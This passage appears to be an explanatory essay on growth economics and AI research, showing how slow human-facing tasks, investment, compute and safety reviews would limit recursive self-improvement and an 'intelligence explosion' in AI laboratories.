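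Growth can continue if machines keep taking over more tasks. If they take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 4% a year, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. The paper simulates this kind of growth. As the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income for the few tasks they have left. Like the haircuts, these tasks are expensive because the economy can't do without them.

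### When the tasks produce new ideas

In a second version of the model, the tasks produce new ideas instead of goods. A now stands for the stock of ideas, and researchers, S, take the place of workers. With an elasticity of 0.5:

new ideas per year = A^φ / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/S)

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects research. If φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is below 0, researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work.

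As long as some research tasks stay human and φ is below 1, a single burst of automation does not permanently raise the growth rate. The number of new ideas jumps at first, but as the stock of ideas grows, each year's new ideas add a smaller percentage to it. Growth slows to its old rate, though the economy ends up richer than it would otherwise have been. Steady automation can keep growth higher permanently. For example, with φ at 0 and a constant number of researchers, if machines take over 2% of the remaining research tasks each year, the stock of ideas grows by about 4% a year in the long run and doesn't keep accelerating.

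But under full automation, when β reaches 1, the number of researchers drops out of the formula, and the number of new ideas per year is K × A^φ. New ideas raise output, the economy invests part of the extra output in machines, and the machines produce more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that if φ is above 0, this loop makes output infinite in a finite time.

A simplified case, in which machines grow in step with ideas, shows why. The growth rate is then A^φ. If φ is 0.5, each doubling of the stock of ideas raises the growth rate by 41%. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes about seven and the third five, and the stock becomes infinite after 34 years. In a real economy, something the model leaves out, such as energy or raw materials, would run short first.

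With an elasticity below 1, even 99% automation isn't enough for growth to explode, because the remaining human tasks limit it. But at an elasticity of 0.5, that much automation would let researchers produce up to 10,000 times as many new ideas a year as they would without machines, for a given stock of ideas. With an elasticity of exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth can explode once machines perform a large enough share of the tasks, even if people still perform the rest.

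### A laboratory with 5% human-facing work

We can apply the same reasoning to one AI laboratory. Suppose technical work takes 95% of the time needed for each research result and human-facing work takes the other 5%, with one following the other. If T is technical effort, H is human-facing effort and both start at 1, research output is:

R = 1 / (0.95/T + 0.05/H)

The elasticity here is 0.5. If H stays at 1, research output rises to 6.9 when AI raises T to 10 and to 16.8 when T reaches 100, but it can't exceed 20 however large T gets. With H at 1 this is Amdahl's law, where *p* is 0.95 and *s* is T, because the time for each result is the sum of a technical part that shrinks as T rises and a human-facing part that stays fixed. At T = 100, human-facing work takes as long per result as before, but its share of the total time has risen from 5% to 84%.

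The gain depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows research output with H fixed at 1.

| Elasticity | T = 10 | T = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | None |

An elasticity of zero means the laboratory needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions and has none of either to spare. For example, if every experiment needs one official's consent and the official can't handle any more requests, faster coding doesn't increase the laboratory's output. At an elasticity of 1, the laboratory can always compensate for a shortage of human-facing work by doing more technical work, perhaps by running extra experiments when it can't interview enough users.

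The formula also assumes that the two kinds of work never overlap. If the laboratory can do them side by side, the staff who do the human-facing work are at first busy only a twentieth of the time. They cause no delay until technical work is 19 times as fast, so a tenfold improvement in T gives the full tenfold gain. The ceiling is still 20, but the laboratory gets much closer to it before human-facing work slows it down.

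The calculation so far assumes that the human-facing staff get no help. Suppose the laboratory has 100 employees, 95 doing technical work and five dealing with people. If AI takes over the technical work and all 100 deal with people, H rises twentyfold and the ceiling rises from 20 to 400. The general model also gives 400, from 1/(1 − β)², when machines perform 95% of the tasks, because people can move freely in it to the remaining work.

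A real laboratory might not manage this. An engineer who is excellent at debugging may be a poor negotiator, and investors may want to speak to the chief executive rather than to one of 95 former programmers. More staff also can't make outsiders decide faster. If half of the human-facing time is spent waiting for outsiders, a twentyfold increase in staff speeds up only the other half, and the ceiling falls from 400 to about 38.

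### What past automation suggests

Charles Jones, who helped develop the 2017 model, has since tried to fit a version of it to history. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) covers American private business from 1950 to 2023, along with agriculture and four other industries. Jones and Tonetti took output, labour and capital from government statistics, but no statistics show what share of an industry's tasks machines perform. For this measurement, which they call "heroic", they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over, with percentages for partly automated tasks.

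By this measure, machines performed about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950. They then took over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. On a given task, machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any more tasks. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain) would not have happened. Better machines would have helped little while people still did all the other tasks.

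This result can support either side of the argument about AI research. It suggests that a fixed set of human tasks can hold back almost all progress, but it also shows that the set did not stay fixed, because businesses kept automating more of it for seventy years.

The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If tasks were automated at only half the rate ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The March 2026 draft is labeled preliminary and describes plans to repeat the measurement many times.

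The model uses an elasticity of 0.3. Studies of capital and labour generally find values below 1, and one survey of that research gives an average of 0.3. Computers' share of income in American private business also suggests a value below 1. It has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has increased enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, one would expect its share to have grown.

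With an elasticity this low, automating part of the economy has modest effects even if the machines are extraordinarily productive. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth. If machines became infinitely productive at everything except a remaining 5% of tasks, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. That is a factor of 20 at an elasticity of 0.5 but only 3.6 at 0.3, the same ceilings as in the laboratory example. Afterwards, output per worker would grow only as fast as people improved at the tasks they still did. Jones and Tonetti include negotiating a delicate business deal among their examples of work that people will probably keep for decades.

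In the paper's projections, automation speeds itself up, since automated research produces ideas that allow further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last human tasks.

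These results have changed a good deal between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and projected that the acceleration would raise output 4% above the steady-growth path by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They also compared futures with and without a small set of tasks that machines never take over, and output per person was much the same in both for 75 years. A few permanently human tasks may therefore matter little while people still do a lot of other work.

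Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes the 4% figure and argues that the two groups disagree largely because of how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. But some of the bottlenecks economists describe require research taste rather than skill with people. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

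### Bottlenecks inside research

Forecasts for the whole economy give little information about any one field of research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who also worked on the 2017 model, asks how much faster a team with a fixed budget could make progress if AI did some of its tasks. In his model, the answer depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how well it performs them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

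He often uses an elasticity of 0.5, which corresponds to Amdahl's law. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had estimated a median of about 0.5 across several hundred scientific and technical fields. That study relied on differences among human researchers, so it is weaker evidence about how well machines can replace them.

In his model, if the elasticity is 0.5 and AI becomes infinitely productive at some of the work, progress speeds up by at most a factor of 1/s², where s is the share of spending that originally went to the rest of the work.

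| What becomes infinitely productive | Remaining share of spending | Most that progress can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and other non-labour inputs do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything that non-labour inputs do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of human research tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human research tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The figures assume that labour initially accounts for two-thirds of research spending. The share is squared because automation raises output in two ways. In the third row, half of the work no longer takes any time or money, which doubles output. The team can then spend its whole budget on the other half, which doubles output again.

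If human-facing work took 5% of a laboratory's spending and AI did everything else, the same rule would again give 400. But that figure holds only if money can buy more human-facing work. Some researchers refused to join Meta even when it offered them enormous pay, and an AI company can't pay a regulator to decide faster.

Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them. Under his assumptions, AI has to take over roughly half of human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however intelligent it is. If it took over 80%, being ten times as productive as today's machines would be enough. For example, he notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

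He also expects large differences between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, a superintelligent system might speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments would limit the speedup. AI research falls in between, since most of its work happens on computers but its experiments can run for months.

### Getting around a bottleneck

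Critics of these models have three main replies. The first is that people notice what is slowing them down and put more effort into it. When code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company built an automated reviewer. In the laboratory example, the ceiling doubles each time the laboratory halves the time its human-facing work takes, from 20 to 40 and then to 80. If negotiations kept delaying a laboratory's training runs, the laboratory would have a strong reason to prepare contracts earlier or to train AI to draft them.

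The economists' models already allow for some of this. In the 2017 model, people move to the remaining tasks. In Benjamin Jones's model, a research team shifts its budget, and in Jones and Tonetti's, new ideas speed up automation. None of these models can establish how quickly effort removes a particular bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues admit that economists don't know enough to say whether automation will outpace the tendency of automated work to shrink as a share of the economy.

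The second reply is that a laboratory can redesign its work to eliminate a slow task. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks and treat inventions as better ways of doing them. In their view, for example, farmers have always tilled the soil but now use a satellite-guided tractor. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, disputes both the fixed set of tasks and how tightly the slow ones limit growth. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly because of earlier automation, whereas Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13%.

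Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model how such a redesign might happen. They treat production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. Firms group the steps into jobs by weighing the benefits of specialisation against the cost of coordinating people. As a result, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better.

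Suppose AI analyses an experiment in an hour, a manager takes a day to discuss the result with another team, and AI then needs an hour to set up the next experiment. If AI chose the next experiment itself, it might make a slightly worse choice but finish the cycle in two hours instead of more than a day. The laboratory could then run about a dozen experiments in the time it used to spend on one. The discussion would no longer set the pace, even though AI had not become any better at talking to the other team.

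Laboratories have already dropped some contact between colleagues in this way, such as the small favours at Anthropic and the office hours at OpenAI. They can't drop a legally required permit, and they would be unwise to drop a safety review. A model with a fixed set of tasks is therefore likely to overestimate delays between colleagues more than delays that outsiders cause.

The third reply is that slow growth in the whole economy is compatible with very fast change in one industry. In Jones and Tonetti's data, productivity in the American computer industry grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, a more than 45-fold increase overall. At 1.2% a year, the average for private business since 1950, it would have risen by about 40% over the same 30 years.

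Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise national output by about 2% at most if the elasticity is 0.5 or lower. AI could therefore transform software development with little visible effect on national output. A forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 depends mostly on hospitals, building sites and schools, and AI researchers don't have to wait for them before training the next model.

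## What slow human tasks would do to the speed of AI progress

Forecasts for the whole economy combine AI laboratories with hospitals and building sites. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research separately. It examines when that research would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. We can use the model to work out where slow work with people would weaken this acceleration and where it would make no difference.

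### From better algorithms to better researchers

The model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700. Efficiency feeds back into research in three steps:

1. Researchers and AI systems find improvements to the algorithms.
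2. The better algorithms make the next model more capable, even with the same training compute.
3. The more capable model helps to find further improvements.

Past discoveries also affect research directly, as in the 2017 growth model.

Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. This differs from the elasticity of substitution.

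| Symbol | What rises by 1% | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| a | Algorithmic efficiency | The rate of new improvements, through past discoveries alone |
| b | AI capability | The rate of new improvements |
| c | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |

Efficiency raises capability, which in turn speeds up research, so the strength of this route is b × c. Progress accelerates by itself if:

a + b × c > 1

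The threshold is 1 because, once the algorithms are 1% more efficient, researchers have to find improvements 1% faster to keep up the same percentage growth.

If a is 0.5, b is 0.5 and c is 0.7, the total is 0.85, which is too low. The table compares this total with two higher ones, assuming that efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time.

| Total | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
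|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 12 months | 13.3 months | 14.8 months | 16.4 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.15 | 12 months | 10.8 months | 9.7 months | 8.8 months |

If the total stayed at 1.15, efficiency would become infinite after about ten years. Cunningham and colleagues call it an "intelligence explosion" when capabilities go to infinity in this way. They think the elasticities will probably change first, because some input will run short.

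That input could be people. In the hypothetical laboratory where human-facing work takes 5% of the time for each research result, a 1% increase in technical effort at first raises research output by 0.95%. The same increase adds only 0.66% once technical effort is ten times as great, and 0.16% once it is a hundred times as great. If b fell in proportion to the drop from 0.95% to 0.66% while a stayed at 0.5, their total would fall from 1.15 to about 0.95, and the acceleration would end even though AI had become no worse at technical work.

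### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff numbers and computing capacity have grown at roughly the same pace, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1.

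They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of training compute has come with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. To sustain the next doubling, those 4.5 points have to make research roughly twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive than the older one did.

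A rough estimate for recent years is that each point raised productivity by 9%. The estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because studies had not clearly found any benefit from AI in engineering when Anthropic released it in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and the estimate spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026 evenly over those points. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise productivity by about half, but the condition requires a doubling.

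Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. It is also a gain in each person's output, and labour is only one input to research. The comparison is slightly mismatched because the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point rose. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 3%, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by about 15% to produce the same fourfold gain, and Anthropic would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing.

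The required gain is uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year once all parts of training are counted. If so, and if research effort still only triples, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, less than the estimated gain of 9%. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew faster for the same progress, the return to research would be lower and the required gain would be higher.

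We therefore can't tell from these figures how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Laboratories could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single measure of capability treats an AI system that writes efficient training code as though it were also better at calming an angry customer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try a version with two kinds of capability. Narrow capabilities help to improve algorithms, and broad ones affect economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for acceleration:

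a + (response of improvements to narrow capability) × (response of narrow capability to efficiency) > 1

Most human-facing skills are broad by this definition. An AI system that negotiates well or wins the trust of a hospital's managers can earn a laboratory money, but these skills don't make a training algorithm run faster. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate while AI remained clumsy with people.

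The condition still includes the human-facing tasks, though, even if it doesn't include AI's skill at them. If three executives have to approve every training run, the laboratory depends on their time, whether or not an AI could write a persuasive request. Their time is part of the human labour in the model, and a shortage of it weakens the effect of AI capability on new improvements. The same applies to managing researchers, as long as the laboratory employs many of them.

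Cunningham and colleagues admit that the clean division is a strong simplification. In practice, they expect AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, including mathematics, much ordinary programming, and research on algorithms. Progress on these tasks might also help with harder subjects. For instance, a narrow system might discover how a model can learn from very few examples, which would also help the model deal with people.

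Without such spillovers, broad skills might not improve at an accelerating rate even if algorithms do. Each gain in efficiency would also have to add as much to broad capability as the last one did. A shortage of data could prevent this, since a laboratory can't speed up the collection of long-term evidence from users.

AI may also help with only some kinds of algorithm. Suppose a training run spends half of its computing power on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider such spurts likely.

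### When better models pay for more computers

The core loop leaves out money, which Tom Davidson included in his 2023 compute-centric model of AI takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) notes that that model covered chip research, spending on computing and the effects of partial automation. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks in research and the wider economy, and the remaining tasks hold back progress. Davidson assumed that people would move to those tasks immediately, but recognised that delays in doing so would slow takeoff.

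He also assumed that investment would rise quickly once enough companies and governments saw what AI could do. He accepted that takeoff might be slower if AI companies could not raise money for training runs costing much more than, say, $5 billion, but he did not model how investors would decide. OpenAI's March 2026 round of $122 billion was more than 20 times that $5 billion, although the money also has to pay for much besides training.

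Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops to their model. Better capability raises output, part of the output pays for more computing power and data, and these raise capability again. Output can mean national income, one company's revenue, or the company's whole budget, which for most laboratories depends more on what investors expect than on current sales. In every version, the loops work only if people outside the laboratory buy, invest or give permission.

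The condition for acceleration becomes:

core loop + economic loops > 1

Here the strength of the core loop is b × c / (1 − a), which comes from rearranging the earlier condition. With the invented values above, it is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. There are also two economic loops. In one, money buys training compute and data, which make the next model more capable. In the other, money buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms. Both loops' strengths are proportional to how much output rises when capability rises by 1%.

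Suppose each economic loop has a strength of 0.2. The last column shows what happens if capability adds only half as much to output. All the figures are invented.

| Loop | Original strength | Strength if capability adds half as much to output |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms through better models | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Money for training compute and data | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Money for experiments and AI researchers | 0.2 | 0.1 |
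| Total | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In this example, the core loop can't sustain an acceleration alone, but the three loops together can. If capability adds half as much to output, the total falls below 1 and the acceleration ends, even though the research loop hasn't changed. So human-facing skills can matter again after dropping out of the core condition.

Being bad at sales does not necessarily have this effect. Suppose a laboratory's revenue goes from $10 billion to $20 billion and then $40 billion as its models' capability doubles twice. A laboratory with a worse sales team might instead earn $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion. It can afford fewer computers, but its revenue still doubles with capability, so its economic loops are as strong as the first laboratory's. The loops weaken if slow sales keep revenue from growing as fast as capability. Revenue might rise only from $10 billion to $14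 billion and then $20 billion, perhaps because each large customer takes a year to negotiate with and the laboratory has few negotiators. That would halve the response of output to capability, as in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues also assume that 1% more output leads to 1% more investment in computing power and data. Local opposition could break that link by preventing laboratories from turning money into working computers. They cite a report in The Economist that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

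These loops take longer than improving an algorithm because new clusters can take years to finance and build. Cunningham and colleagues left them out of the calibration partly for that reason. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* nevertheless rates them as more likely to sustain an acceleration. It puts the chance at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips, each taken alone. These figures are judgments based on qualitative arguments, but if they are roughly right, the loop with the best odds also depends most on investors, builders and officials.

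The three loops can also support one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where discoveries in one sector help the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Growth in this model can therefore be explosive even if humans still do most of the work outside software, including most work with people. The result depends on full automation of software research, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory whose software research still has to wait for people.

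### Acceleration from software alone

If AI could speed up progress in its own software on a fixed stock of computers, a laboratory would not need a new investor or building permit for each advance. Eth and Davidson argue in their 2025 article for Forethought that such acceleration is plausible. They consider a time when AI does all AI research, and ask whether better software would produce enough additional research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

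Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual test for whether progress would accelerate once AI does all the research. At that point, doubling the efficiency of AI software would let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. In the past, people have had to supply the growth in research effort. If software efficiency has grown faster than that effort, progress should accelerate when efficiency gains supply the additional researchers. Eth and Davidson conclude that efficiency probably has grown faster. They think AI could become dramatically more capable within months of taking over the research.

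*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of this return, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A return above 1 favours acceleration.

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | About 1.2 |
| Language models | 1.89 |
| Eth and Davidson, from several fields | A range of 1 to 4 |

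The estimates lie on both sides of the threshold, and their error ranges are wide. If the chess figure is right, each round of progress would help research less than the next round requires, so research would slow down even if no human task delayed it.

Eth and Davidson also consider the time needed for training runs and the computing power needed for experiments. In a summary from Forethought, they argue that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so each could take less and less time. This argument holds for runs that a laboratory can shorten, but not for a regulator's decision or a three-month user trial. A fully automated loop has no such steps by definition, so we can infer little from the case for software-only acceleration about what happens if some remain.

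Computing power might also limit research, which would make the laboratory depend on investors again. If AI researchers and experiments are strong complements, a million extra AI researchers are of little use without more computers to test their ideas. The laboratory would then need outside money much sooner than if clever researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experimental compute. They used changes in the relative prices of the two, since a laboratory that can easily replace one with the other should buy more of whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from fixed proportions, where more researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments, to easy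 replacement, where they can do without many of the experiments.

A direct experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Larger training runs may be necessary even if experiments are not. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, an improvement might be useless until the laboratory has a bigger computer. Acceleration from software alone would then stop, and the next advance would have to wait for money and construction. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that laboratories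 may have developed algorithms for large computers because they expected to have them, and might have found different algorithms if computing power had been fixed.

### How fast the human share has to shrink

A laboratory's progress can accelerate before every task is automated. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli works out how fast that must be for AI research.

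Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI either can or can't do a given task, however many copies of it the laboratory runs. People must do the tasks that AI can't, and all the tasks are complements.

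Acceleration then has two requirements:

- AI has to produce more and more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Otherwise the laboratory spreads a fixed stock of computers over more tasks and gains little.
- The share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. Otherwise people become the limit, however efficient AI is at everything else.

The second requirement comes from the ceiling in the 2017 growth model, here in its general form:

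most research possible = L / h^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ, so the ceiling rises nearly sixfold each time h halves. Research can keep accelerating if the ceiling rises faster than new ideas become harder to find. If h shrinks too slowly, growth eventually levels off or declines.

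By his figures, h has to shrink by at least 28% a year if research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year, as it recently has. With Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity of 0.3, h would have to shrink by about 45% a year. American business automated at a little under 2% a year, so AI research has to automate far faster than that to accelerate by itself.

Tadepalli estimates that better software shrinks the share of work left to humans by more than two-thirds a year. He starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

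To allow for uncertainty, he repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both requirements met, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only efficiency is too slow | 37% |
| Only the human share shrinks too slowly | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. A more reliable finding is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. The human share was the only obstacle in just 7%, which gives some support to the technical view of AI research.

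However, the estimate is less reassuring for human-facing work. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, and he takes the lengths from tests of software and research tasks. AI might still be unable to handle an hour-long negotiation after it had learned to do month-long programming projects. If such tasks made up 1% of research and could never be automated, h would stop shrinking at 1% and the second requirement would eventually fail. The ceiling would still be very high if all the researchers could move to that last 1%, but they can't make decisions that belong to outsiders.

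Tadepalli also holds computing power fixed and counts only the part used to run AI researchers. His model therefore leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which are the shortages that would make a laboratory seek more money from its investors.

### What a human-facing bottleneck would do to takeoff

Suppose a laboratory's first model takes 12 months of technical work, and each model halves the technical work needed for the next. The table shows how long each model takes with different human-facing tasks on the critical path.

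| Model | No human-facing wait | One wait of two months | One month's wait for every model | Review that starts at one month and doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| Second | 6 months | 8 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Third | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 months | 9.5 months |
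| Fifth | 0.8 months | 0.8 months | 1.8 months | 16.8 months |

A human-facing task does not affect takeoff if, as the cycle gets shorter, there is still enough spare time to finish it without delaying the research. Without waits, all the models in this example would take less than 24 months in total, however many there were. A laboratory that started with enough money for two years would therefore never have to wait for an investor, unless it needed more computers before then.

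A single wait delays every later model by two months but doesn't reduce the pace of progress. Repeated waits also have little effect on the pace if they shrink as fast as the technical work. If a one-month wait halved with each model, as the technical work does, every model would take only about 8% longer than with no wait.

A recurring wait that never shrinks limits the pace of progress. The laboratory in the third scenario can't produce more than one model a month, however fast its technical work becomes, but its models can keep improving. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), whether gains compound depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up later research, compared with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the first effect is 1.5 times the second, gains compound even if each cycle includes a long delay. But when research is very fast, a small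 gain can grow by a factor of at most about 1.5 in each cycle. With six-month cycles, it could grow about elevenfold in three years, but only about fivefold if approval added three months to every cycle.

A temporary spurt happens when the loop is strong enough at first but human work weakens it as the volume of research grows. In the last scenario, each new model gives the same reviewers twice as much to read. The third model arrives faster than the second, but then the laboratory slows down. Burtsev allows for this by counting only the part of each gain that survives testing and review and reaches the next model. If 60% survives, a ratio of 1.5 falls to 0.9, and gains no longer compound. More reviewers or a reliable automatic check could restore the acceleration.

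OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were closest to the single wait, since each ended within weeks. OpenAI also wants laboratories to prepare a safety case for every frontier reinforcement learning run, which would make the wait recur. This would set a ceiling on the speed of progress if the leaders always needed a month to read the safety case, and could end a spurt if they had more to read with each new model. The wait might shrink along with the rest of the cycle if AI tools could make the evidence quicker to check without making it less reliable.
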